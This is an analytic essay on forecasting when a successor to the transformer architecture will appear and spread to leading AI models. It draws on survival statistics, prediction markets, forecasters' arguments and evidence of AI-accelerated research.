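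| Treatment of the unfinished case | $n$ | $T$ | Chance of adoption within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 1 | 3 | 50% |
| Count it as an adoption after three years | 2 | 6 | 56% |
| Count only its waiting time | 1 | 6 | 33% |

Only the last row uses the evidence correctly. Leaving out the disappointing case means counting only the success, and treating that case as an adoption is even worse.

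The transformer's four main challengers have gone a combined 25.5 years without completely taking over. Adding that total to the transformer's three years lowers the estimated chance of adoption within three years to about 10%. But this overstates the evidence, because the four periods overlapped and shared a cause, the laboratories' steady success with transformers. Adding only the longest period, 8.4 years, gives 21%.

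If no architecture in the class has reached the milestone, then $n = 0$ and the formula gives a 100% chance that the next lag exceeds any given number of years. This result is a failure of the prior, which puts unlimited weight on rates close to zero until at least one adoption occurs. A forecaster who counts only total replacement of attention in a leading model therefore has to use an adoption from outside the class, and the transformer is the obvious choice.

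### Slow, or never?

If the rate of adoption is constant, the standard deviation of the lags should equal their mean. For the six architectures, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is about 1.0 with the earliest start dates and 1.3 with the later ones. A ratio above 1 would suggest that the chance of adoption falls with time, or that some architectures are easier to adopt than others. Ord shows that a mixture of different constant rates looks just like a falling rate across the whole group. Six lags rounded to whole years can't show whether the rate is constant.

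With more data, statisticians would fit a Weibull distribution, in which the chance of lasting beyond time $t$ is $e^{-(t/\tau)^\kappa}$. The scale $\tau$ sets how long things last. The shape $\kappa$ is 1 if the rate of ending is constant, below 1 if it falls over time and above 1 if it rises. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) fitted this distribution to six groups of Wikipedia content and found shapes between 0.17 and 0.35, so the content that had survived longest was the least likely to change soon. The smallest group had 163 items, and nobody has a list of that many architectures with agreed start and end dates.

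The assumption that every architecture eventually succeeds is plainly false, and it is easy to relax. Let $q$ be the chance that laboratories ever adopt a promising new design, and let $S(x)$ be the chance that the lag exceeds $x$ if they do. The chance of adoption within $x$ years is then $q(1 - S(x))$. If the design is still waiting after $s$ years, the chance that it will ever succeed falls to

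$$\frac{q\,S(s)}{q\,S(s) + 1 - q}$$

If $q = 20\%$ and the lag distribution comes from the one three-year case, a new design has a 10% chance of adoption in its first three years. If it has not been adopted by then, the chance that it will ever succeed drops to 11%, and the chance of adoption in the next three years is under 4%. Without the allowance for failure, the chance of adoption would be 50% in the first three years and, if the design had not been adopted by then, 33% in the next three.

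The 40% of curriculum teams that gave up play the same role in Flyvbjerg's story, and Davidson similarly starts with a 10% to 20% probability that AGI can't be built. For architectures, $q$ is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. A long wait could reflect either a low $q$ or a low rate of adoption, so unfinished cases alone can't show whether a design will be adopted late or never.

### Putting the two waits together

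By December 2026 the transformer is nine and a half years old. If the adoption lag is exactly $L$ years, an architecture that nobody has published yet has to arrive within $4 - L$ years to reach leading models by December 2030, and Lindy's law gives

$$P = \frac{4 - L}{9.5 + 4 - L}$$

The chance is about 10% if adoption takes three years, 24% if it takes one year and 28% if it takes three months. Even instant adoption would raise it only to 30%, because most of the uncertainty is about whether a successor arrives at all.

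The next table repeats the calculation with the two other assumptions about arrival: a prior median wait of 20 years and research effort that doubles every three years. All the entries are illustrative.

| Assumption about arrival | Lag of three months | Lag of one year | Lag of three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior median wait of 20 years | 11% | 9% | 3% |
| Lindy's law | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Lindy's law, with effort doubling every three years | 61% | 53% | 23% |

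Over a four-year horizon, changing the adoption lag (moving across a row) changes the probability by a factor of about three, while changing the assumption about arrival (moving down a column) changes it by a factor of five or more. The arrival assumption therefore matters more, even though the history of the transformer provides much more evidence about the lag. The lag matters less over longer periods. With ten years to go, Lindy's law gives 51% for a lag of three months and 42% for a lag of three years.

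A fixed lag is unrealistic, since it treats the time from one past case as a certainty. The alternative is to average over every possible arrival date $y$, weighting each by the chance that the remaining time is enough:

$$\int_0^4 \frac{9.5}{(9.5+y)^2}\cdot\frac{4-y}{3+(4-y)}\,dy \approx 0.12$$

The first factor is the probability density that Lindy's law gives to arrival after $y$ years, and the second is the chance of adoption in the time left, estimated from the one three-year case. The result, 12%, is a little higher than the 10% for a fixed three-year lag, because with an uncertain lag, an architecture that arrives in 2028 or later still has some chance of being adopted in time. If the one case is instead the first GPT's single year, the result is 19%.

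These calculations don't need a further discount for designs that laboratories never adopt, as long as the arrival rate includes only architectures that prove as important as the transformer. A forecaster who instead counts every promising paper should apply the discount, but such papers appear far more often than once in nine years. Applying the low success rate of promising papers to the rare arrivals of true successors would count the failures twice.

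These estimates assume that nobody has invented the successor yet. If it is published in December 2026, only the adoption lag remains, and the one past case, which took three years, gives a 57% chance of adoption by December 2030. If it came out three years ago, as Mamba did, the three years without adoption raise $T$ from three to six, and the chance is $4/(6+4)$, or 40%. That is more than three times the 12% chance for an architecture that has not been invented.

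The 40% applies only if the published design is the successor. A forecaster who sees a one-in-four chance that the successor has been in print for three years should weight the two cases by those odds, which gives 19%. At even odds, the result is 26%. Forecasters can improve their estimate of the chance that the successor is already in print more than any other input, because they can test existing designs at larger scale, whereas no experiment can show when somebody will have a new idea.

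## What have forecasters concluded from the case?

Forecasters who reason from the transformer's history mostly expect its successor to prove powerful within about three years of its discovery. They disagree about when that discovery will come and whether AI needs a successor to become as capable as people. One forecaster rejects the precedent and expects a far more abrupt change.

### A transformer every five years

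In 2022 John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), explained how the case shaped his estimate of when AGI would arrive. He had three premises:

- Deep learning was about one transformer-sized advance short of human-level AI. If new models improved on those of 2022 as much as those had improved on the models before the transformer, he expected them to be at least human-level.
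- The transformer had come about five years into the deep learning boom, and five more years had passed since, so the next advance was due.
- Transformers had needed two to three years to produce impressive results, so the next advance would need time as well.

Taken at face value, the premises implied human-level AI in the second half of the 2020s. Wentworth gave only a 20–30% chance that it would arrive in about five years. The five-year gap was a single case, and it was shorter than the 10 to 15 years he would have expected from earlier waves of AI research. He also thought the next step looked technically harder. In his median scenario, a couple of years would pass without a major advance, after which he would expect a considerably longer wait.

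Nobody has publicly shown a new architecture of that importance in the four years since. Wentworth was right to promise a longer estimate, but the gap justifies only a modest change. A forecaster might start with even odds between two constant rates, one advance every five years on average and one every fifteen. The chance of a four-year gap is $e^{-4/5}$, or 45%, at the faster rate and $e^{-4/15}$, or 77%, at the slower one. After such a gap, the forecaster should give the slower rate a probability of 63%, up from 50%.

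The gap fits his median scenario. His first premise has held up less well, because progress evidently wasn't slow without new architectures. Models that still rely on attention have gone from writing passable essays to proving famous theorems.

Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024 and write out a chain of thought before they answer, complicate the verdict. Wentworth had asked for a shift in "algorithms, architectures, etc.", and he excluded diffusion models because they didn't open up whole new classes of applications. Reasoning models meet that standard fairly easily. Astral Codex Ten lists them with the transformer as landmarks, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compares the breakthrough to the discovery of scaling laws, according to StationLM's transcript of a conversation with him. If reasoning models count, the gap after the transformer was seven years, and Wentworth's rhythm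 was a little fast but not badly wrong.

Reasoning models don't count as a new architecture, since a laboratory can train an ordinary transformer to reason this way. Anyone who uses Wentworth's rhythm to estimate when the transformer's successor will arrive has to account for the nine and a half years that have passed without one.

A more recent candidate is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released at the start of September 2026. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) discusses rumours that it is a looped transformer. It scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that mixes logic puzzles and generalisation, against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That gap looks like a qualitative change, but on an index of coding tasks Raschka found the model at the frontier and not far ahead of others. Because the design is only rumoured, outsiders can't tell whether the model is looped, or how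 much looping contributed to either result.

### Granting the sceptics their premise

In May 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued that even if language models can't become AGI, there are no grounds for treating AGI as remote. If AGI needs an advance as large as the transformer, he puts the chance of one within three years at 25%. If it needs one as large as deep learning itself, which he dates to 2010, he gives the same chance over about five years. Laboratories could then scale up the advance on computers they already own.

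The law gave only about a 6% chance of a transformer-sized advance between May and December 2026, so the lack of one in those seven months is hardly evidence either way.

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of landmark. Alexander's list runs from the neural networks of the 1950s to the reasoning models of 2024. If AGI needs something only as important as reasoning models, which are about two years old, the 25% point is eight months away. If it needs something as basic as the multi-layer perceptron, which he dates to 1967, that point is almost 20 years away. Alexander picks the transformer because critics such as LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong with language models. That is fair to those critics, but the same rule gives a much longer forecast for anyone who thinks the mistake came earlier.

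He also calls Lindy's law an upper bound on the wait. He argues that new discoveries may get harder to find, but that fields usually add researchers fast enough to compensate, and that AI is adding them at an unprecedented pace. This supports expecting a shorter wait, but it doesn't make the law an upper bound. A forecaster who gives weight to the 20 years between the LSTM and the transformer would estimate a longer wait.

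His claim that scaling up took most of the five years to ChatGPT is only partly right. The growth from the first GPT to GPT-3 took 23 of the 65 months. Before the first GPT, researchers were still working out pretraining, and the 30 months after GPT-3 included work on training with human ratings and considerable commercial hesitation. A new architecture might skip those delays too, so the conclusion could still be right, but the fact that the computers already exist is not enough to support it.

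The scenario also contains a tension, because Alexander expects laboratories to leave new architectures alone for as long as scaling language models keeps working. A successor published in 2028 could then go years without a large training run because transformers were doing well. This delay hardly matters for a forecast of AGI, since language models would still be advancing, but it does matter to a safety researcher who wants to know when models' reasoning will stop being readable.

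### Two years or less

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects much less warning. He puts zero to two years between the time a new kind of AI looks irrelevant to AGI and the time it reaches superintelligence, meaning that it figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. What he has in mind is a learning algorithm like the brain's, a bigger change than a new architecture. He argues as follows:

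1. The human cortex proves that such an algorithm exists. It is roughly one uniform learning system, and its design fits in the genome, so its core should be fairly simple.
2. The algorithm needs very little computation. Byrnes guesses that one gaming GPU could train a human-level version from scratch. He cites the separate curves that Kaplan and colleagues found for LSTMs and transformers as evidence that a different algorithm can have a different relation between computation and performance.
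3. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text. A brain-like system would have to work its way up from nothing, so it would do little of note until its developers had almost finished it.
4. From its first impressive results, superintelligence would therefore take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, assumes millions.

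On this view, the transformer is a poor guide. Part of the five years from the first large language models in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023 was spent building data centres and training a large pool of experts, and Byrnes's paradigm would need neither. He still uses those five years to show how much can change in a short time. He guesses that the new paradigm will arrive 5 to 25 years from 2025, but adds "who knows".

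He starts counting later than a measure of adoption lag would. A method can be in print for decades and still look irrelevant, so a long wait after the first paper can still end in a sudden change. Diffusion models followed this pattern, drawing little attention for five years and then taking the lead in image generation within about two more. But they needed large training runs and remained specialized, so they support only the idea that the change can be sudden.

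#### The Riemann hypothesis, before and after

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to answer the obvious objection that somebody would already have found so powerful an algorithm. Nobody had proved the conjecture, even though a proof would bring a million dollars and lasting fame. He added that the proof need not be extraordinarily complicated, since many proofs that look elegant afterwards took a great deal of work to discover.

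The example is now out of date. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", Understanding AI, November 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026).

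Byrnes's logical point still holds. The proof went undiscovered for 167 years despite the money and fame on offer, so a powerful learning algorithm could also have escaped notice. But a model helped find the proof, which weakens another part of his essay. He expected language models to remain useful tools in the same class as search engines and code libraries, and doubted that they would become good enough to work as researchers. A model that helps find what generations of mathematicians missed might also help find a missing algorithm, and sooner than in 5 to 25 years.

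That inference is limited because a computer can check every step of a proof, while the only way to learn whether an architecture works at scale is to train it, which is usually expensive. This limit mostly doesn't apply in Byrnes's own scenario, because his algorithm would be cheap to test.

#### Preparing for something that looks useless

If the warning lasts two years at most, safety work that takes longer has to begin before the new paradigm seems to matter. Byrnes wants researchers to work out alignment methods and procedures for testing such systems in isolation while they are still capable only of toy demonstrations. He studies the brain for this reason.

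He doubts that the usual safeguards would help. Governments could watch every large data centre and still miss a project that needs only a handful of chips, and he thinks tens of thousands of groups could run one. Researchers couldn't count on the new AI for help with alignment either, because by the time it was good enough to contribute, inventing superintelligence would be easier for it than solving alignment. A cautious group with a big lead might slow things down, but only by months.

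The argument for early work is stronger than the forecast behind it, because even a small chance of such a short warning justifies some preparation. Byrnes also points out that people routinely plan 25 years ahead for things like infrastructure and retirement.

#### Would a half-finished version be useful?

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that a weaker version of the new paradigm would come first. Developers could combine it with language models, so its gains would partly blend into existing trends, and they would probably run it at enormous scale. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

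He doesn't think a simple core guarantees quick development. He suggests that thirty pages could explain the core of a modern language model, which still took many years of research to develop. He also expects developers to add imitation of human data to any new paradigm, because that would make early versions useful sooner.

Byrnes had compared his paradigm to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. He argued that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, and that going far beyond takes little more. Greenblatt estimated the extra computation using Go, where ten times the computation seems to raise a program's skill by two to four standard deviations of the human range. A strongly superhuman player is about 5.5 standard deviations above a skilled one, a gap he converts to between 30 and 300 times the computation.

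He expects AI in general to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase once it matches top people. At that rate the same climb takes

$$10^{5.5/1.2} \approx 38{,}000$$

times the computation. How long that lasts depends on where the climb begins. A system that starts on one gaming GPU could cover most of the distance by moving into an existing data centre. One that already fills the data centre, as Greenblatt expects, would have to wait for better algorithms or more chips.

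Byrnes replied that imitation would get in the way, just as a person who reflexively repeated what others said in the same situation would understand less. He thinks a mixture would end up no better than a language model. His forecast covers only the period after the new system does things that language models can't, so a disappointing mixture wouldn't count against it, and the forecast is hard to test in advance.

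Another commenter objected that evolution works by small steps that must each be useful, so a partial copy of the brain's algorithm should be useful too. Someone replied that an engineer who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may get no use from it until the last piece is in place, even though the earlier engines it developed from all worked.

The history of language models favours Greenblatt's view. Attention improved recurrent networks for almost three years before it replaced them, and linear attention reached Kimi K3 alongside full attention. But these are all designs within deep learning, and Byrnes claims that the next paradigm won't behave like them. The precedent can show that gradual mixing is normal among related architectures, but not that a brain-like algorithm would mix in the same way.

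### A wager with four weeks to run

Jonathan Frankle of Harvard and Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech have a bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still have the best results on most language-processing benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that it will, and Rush bet against him. These terms are from Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a market that mirrors the bet.

Rush explained his bet on the CS224U podcast in October 2022 (*Podcast episode*, 2022). He had been impressed by S4, an early state-space model. He had also just prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, and had concluded that nothing essential was different and that code from 2017 would still look familiar. He made the bet partly to show confidence in small academic groups, which he hoped could still come up with something radically new.

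Even so, Rush already expected to lose the bet, which he said was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing. He thought teams that train very large models would avoid major changes even if a better architecture existed, because they have to plan years ahead, gather the computers and build the software. He also expected chipmakers to build the transformer into their hardware, which would make alternatives harder to explore.

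Neither the proposition nor Rush's explanation settles what "Transformer-like" means. Rush said he would have to talk to Frankle about a diffusion model built mostly from transformer blocks. A Manifold user reported that Rush would count a mixture-of-experts model as a transformer if its experts are transformers. When another user asked about hybrids such as Jamba, a trader suggested that a transformer with supporting parts should qualify as long as those parts would not be breakthroughs on their own, but this doesn't bind Rush or Frankle. A hybrid like Kimi K3, which uses linear attention in three-quarters of its attention layers, would probably count as "Transformer-like", though the terms leave room for dispute.

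*Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art...* (2024), written by the users will_aldred and elifland on the forecasting site Metaculus, is nearly the same question about the same day, but the two sites' forecasts differed widely.

| Site | Date | Chance that transformers still lead | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | October 2024 | 72% | 13 |
| Manifold | August 2025 | 56% | 126 |
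| Metaculus | September 2025 | 90% | 16 |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | 98% | 19 |
| Manifold | April 2026 | 64% | 129 |

Doubt about the verdict explains the gap better than the difference in wording does, because traders on Manifold are forecasting how an informal bet between two people will end as well as which models will lead. The wording alone should make Manifold's figure the higher of the two, since "transformer-like" is broader than "transformer".

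The sites also collect opinions differently. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts, and with fewer than 20 forecasters, a few changes of mind can move the result a long way. Manifold's price moves only when somebody trades, and its users trade with play money. In August 2025 a person certain that transformers would still lead could have bought at 56% and expected to gain almost 80% on the stake by January 2027. Few people traded to correct the price, presumably because the winnings weren't worth much. The Metaculus figure was probably closer to the truth, but both forecasts are weak evidence because so few people took part.

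Other Manifold markets show how much depends on the treatment of mixed designs:

- Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* counts a significant fusion of a transformer with other components as a new architecture, provided that it is also much better in some important way. It stood at 46% in August 2025, with three traders.
- Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* gives a result too close to call to the transformer, on the grounds that nothing has clearly surpassed it.
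- Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* requires self-attention at the model's core but allows a list of modifications. Traders put the chance at 63%.

A hybrid that matches the best transformers could therefore count as a new architecture in one prediction market and as a win for the transformer in another.

Frankle looks almost certain to win. Every leading model with a public design still uses attention, and GPT-6 Astra is rumoured to be a looped transformer, which would still be very "Transformer-like". Rush was partly right about state-space layers, which did reach some very large models, but alongside attention rather than in place of it.

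### Altman's bet

Altman made a looser bet in 2026, that researchers could still find an architecture "as big of a gain as transformers" were over LSTMs. He advised his audience to look for such a breakthrough with AI's help. Marcus quotes him from a recorded talk in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. Altman was speaking at TreeHacks, a student hackathon at Stanford, which he opened on 14 February according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026).

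Altman reasons that one change of architecture brought a very large gain and models are now clever enough to help with research, so another such gain is there to find. He gave neither a date nor a probability, so his prediction can't be proved wrong, however much time passes. Later gains can still be compared with the transformer's. Estimates of its advantage over LSTMs at 2017 budgets range from 7-fold to 80-fold, while Moonshot puts the gain from everything new in Kimi K3, including better data, at about 2.5-fold.

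Marcus, a long-standing critic of scaling, reads the remark as an admission that bigger language models won't lead to AGI. That reading doesn't fit the rest of the talk, in which Altman told the students that anyone then in their second year would graduate into a world with AGI, by about 2028. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* reports that later in 2026 he called betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, goes further in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* and considers it settled that text models will reach AGI.

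The two beliefs are compatible, because a laboratory can expect its current architecture to be good enough and still want one that does the same work with a tenth of the computation. OpenAI also has a financial reason to be optimistic about both, since it spends far more than it earns and depends on investors.

OpenAI's hiring is better evidence than the remark. It recruited Shazeer as its head of architecture research less than two years after Google had paid about $2.7 billion in a deal to bring him and part of his team back. Huxiu reports Altman as saying that he had waited ten years to work with Shazeer. OpenAI evidently thinks the search for a successor to the transformer is worth a serious effort, though a company of its size can fund that search even if it doesn't expect to find one for years.

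## Would the next change be faster or slower?

A successor to the transformer would probably reach its first leading model at least as fast as the transformer did. Training such a model now costs far more, but laboratories already know how to do pretraining and own the computers. The successor could take longer to spread to most leading models than the transformer did after 2017, because the transformer is much better developed than LSTMs were and laboratories now keep many of their designs secret. AI is also speeding up AI research, but there is little public evidence on whether this includes work on new architectures.

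### GPT-3 for a million dollars

Raising budgets probably accounts for most of the 23 months between the first GPT and GPT-3, and it would hardly delay an architecture published today. According to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), half of GPT-3's pretraining computation costs about $0.5 million on Nvidia's current chips, which puts the whole run at about $1 million. If 10,000 chips each sustain $10^{15}$ operations per second, the run takes

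$$\frac{3.1 \times 10^{23}}{10^4 \times 10^{15}} \approx 31{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

or about nine hours. Alexander's point that the computers already exist is correct as far as it goes.

But a run of that size no longer produces a leading model. Magic says it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a strong open model, with about a fiftieth of the computation. This implies that DeepSeek's model took roughly 25 times as much computation as GPT-3.

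Owning the computers doesn't guarantee a successful training run either, even with a familiar architecture. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by a LessWrong commenter, calls it common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years before early 2026. OpenAI had plenty of chips in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, by OpenAI's own figures, pretraining barely improved over that period.

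A failed run at full scale wastes a lot of money and months of chip time, so managers have good reason to stay with what works. The best counterargument is that laboratories can now forecast a run's result before paying for it. The open research project Marin published a predicted loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, then trained the model and got a slightly lower loss (Liang 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The run used about a third as much computation as GPT-3.

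Such forecasts help a new architecture only if loss reflects the abilities that matter. An accurate forecast might not have revealed the weakness in reasoning that MiniMax found in its linear-attention hybrids, so some of the risk of switching remains.

### Frequent releases, fewer fresh starts

OpenAI took 15 months to go from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Between the end of March 2025 and early March 2026, nine models in a row set records on the research group Epoch AI's capability index, about one every six weeks. A laboratory with a better architecture would not have to wait long to use it in a new release.

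Many of those releases weren't opportunities to change the architecture, though. A developer can improve a model by training the same base model further, but a new architecture usually requires training a base model from scratch. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results.

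New base models are rarer. gw estimates that OpenAI's new base model of about March 2026, code-named Spud, and the one behind GPT-6.2 Astra were five or six months apart, and cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. A lab that produced base models at that pace could switch architectures about twice a year, which is still more often than OpenAI could have between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

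### How reasoning models spread

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI's main rivals released their own public versions within about five months.

| Developer | Early reasoning model | Date | Months after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | November 2024 | 2 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | November 2024 | 2 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 2024 | 3 |
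| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 5 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | February 2025 | 5 |

On Epoch AI's list, reasoning models set every record from March 2025 to March 2026. They therefore went from first use to dominance in about six months, compared with about two years or less for the architectures that took over their fields. Reasoning models also had a large effect. Epoch AI found that progress sped up at about that time on three of its four measures of capability, but not on the fourth, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools.

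This is the fastest recent precedent, but a new architecture could not spread as fast. Reasoning training starts from a finished base model, so a rival can try it on a model it already has. DeepSeek put the cost of the reinforcement learning behind its R1 model at $294,000, about a twentieth of the figure it reported for the base model's main training run. If the attempt fails, the rival can still use its base model. A laboratory that tries a new architecture has to pay to train a new base model.

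Reasoning is also easier to copy than an architecture because a reasoning model's output includes its reasoning. DeepSeek fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, and they learned to reason in a similar way. Training on examples doesn't change a model's architecture. Microsoft AI (2026) later showed that a model can learn to reason without imitating another model. For MAI-Thinking-1, from June 2026, the company improved a base model through small changes to architecture and data, then trained it to reason with many thousands of steps of reinforcement learning.

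A reasoning model generates more text than its base model but runs on much the same chips and software, whereas Kimi K3's linear layers needed new serving code.

### Inventors inside the laboratories

One company invented the transformer in 2017, and another built the first leading language model with it. Laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot now often invent the designs they use, so they can convince themselves that a design works before anyone else hears of it.

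Shazeer's move to OpenAI in June 2026 brings the invention of architectures closer to large-scale training at that company. Besides helping to invent the transformer, he led the 2017 work on sparse experts and was the sole author of the papers that proposed SwiGLU and the shared keys and values behind grouped-query attention. Few people have contributed as many architectural ideas to leading models. But apart from the transformer, these ideas improved parts of a network, so his record gives at least as much reason to expect better transformers as to expect a replacement.

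If a company invents the next architecture in secret, the time to first use should be shorter and the time to dominance longer. OpenAI could build the first GPT within a year because Google had published the transformer and released code. Companies now guard such details. When the nonprofit evaluator METR reported on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. Secrets do still spread when people change jobs, and Shazeer, for example, has left Google twice.

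New companies are widening the search for alternatives to the transformer. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found one that builds models of the physical world, and Inception, a start-up from Stanford, sells text diffusion models. Liquid AI came out of MIT in 2023 with networks inspired by differential equations, but it has since released small models that combine short convolutions with attention, the transformer's central mechanism.

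Magic, which has far fewer chips than the leading laboratories, reports that its pretraining is more than ten times as efficient as that of the leading open models. A run costing about $4 million produced a model with lower perplexity than any public open base model. The gain comes from the whole training recipe, so it can't be credited to architecture, but it shows that a small company can afford a convincing test. To reach the frontier, such a company would still need the money and chips of a large laboratory, or would have to sell itself to one.

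### Better data, same transformer

The LSTM had been the leading architecture for machine translation for less than three years when the transformer was introduced. The transformer has now led for nine years, and researchers have spent that time improving the tools and methods used with it.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the effect of those improvements. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. Because the training texts differed, they compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests instead of by loss. At $10^{19}$ training operations, better data helped as much as using 12.0 times the computation, and better models helped as much as using 3.7 times. Over six years, those gains average about 51% a year from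 data and 24% from models.

All the recipes, from GPT-2's to that of the open model OLMo 2, use transformers, so the comparison can't show how much a change of architecture would help. It was also small, with less than half the computation of the larger transformer of 2017. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less in large models, which have capacity to spare. They also think the main value of model improvements was to make larger runs possible, by keeping training stable and memory use within limits. Measuring efficiency at one small scale doesn't capture that benefit.

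The split between data and models matters a lot to a challenger. Patel and Han found that the two kinds of gain mostly add up independently, with 88% of the variation in scores explained that way. A new architecture could therefore probably use today's better data from its first day. It might not be able to use the optimizers, normalisation and starting values that researchers have tuned for transformers. If none of that carried over, an architecture with a raw advantage of 7.2, the statistical estimate for the transformer over LSTMs, would start out with an advantage of only

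$$\frac{7.2}{3.7} \approx 1.9$$

A team could easily miss a factor of 1.9. In practice, some of the tuning would carry over, and the team would soon replace the rest.

Transformers also improve without any change in pretraining. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that among open reasoning models whose base models have the same perplexity, capability still rises about half as fast as it does among the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A laboratory making progress this way has less reason to risk switching to a new architecture.

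Chips and software favour the transformer too. In 2024, the start-up Etched announced a chip that runs only transformers, and the serving programs that most companies use are designed for models that store keys and values. This is the hardware lottery again, but it is probably a smaller obstacle than it looks, because linear attention and state-space layers consist largely of matrix multiplications, which existing chips do well. AI can now help with the software. In 2025, Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve made one important piece of Gemini's training software 23% faster. A design that suited matrix hardware poorly, as capsule networks did, would still face a serious obstacle.

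### Twice the pace at Anthropic

METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Other figures point the same way. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, cites Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the code is as good as before, Kwa writes, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. At OpenAI, the share of two- to four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速*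 (2026).

The main dispute is over what caused the change at Anthropic. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that is still updated, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's roughly doubled once, in late 2025. Anthropic's change could therefore be the effect of large-scale reasoning training, delayed by a year. If so, reasoning models also spread more slowly than their release dates suggest, because Anthropic had one within five months but needed about a year to get the full benefit.

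dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that they also fit a sudden jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by progress about 1.63 times as fast as before. As for that jump, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as crediting the identifiable gains in Mythos Preview to human research. Anthropic interviewed the people involved but withheld the details. An architectural change could be among them, and so could many other things.

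Faster research shortens the wait for a new architecture more than it shortens the adoption lag, because a large training run takes months however quickly people and agents work. If research on architectures now runs at twice its earlier speed, the next three years will contain six years' worth of work, and Lindy's law gives a 39% chance of a successor in that time instead of 24%. If adoption takes twelve months, including four for the final training run, doubling the speed of everything else cuts it to eight months.

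### The bend in OpenAI's loss curve

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist reported the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the models' results. Their loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

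Huxiu's account of Pachocki's post puts GPT-4 at about 0.91. OpenAI's models began producing a series of pioneering results on open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Another abrupt change may come between 0.68 and 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the newer rate and more than three years at the older one.

The bend in OpenAI's loss curve is a more direct clue to architecture than METR's work on Anthropic, because loss measures a model before reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) stresses that point in a reply that also includes Anthropic's own loss curve. The spread of reasoning training therefore can't have bent OpenAI's curve directly. A better architecture could have, as transformers reached a lower loss than LSTMs. But using more computation, adding more code to the training data or fixing a faulty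 training process would have the same effect.

gw's explanation needs no new architecture. OpenAI's president described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and it appeared at about the time of the bend. On this reading, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied two years of accumulated improvements and then used the spare computation it had built up. gw offers this as the explanation to beat and doesn't claim to know it is true. It also implies that the loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has used up the accumulated ideas, which the next few models will test.

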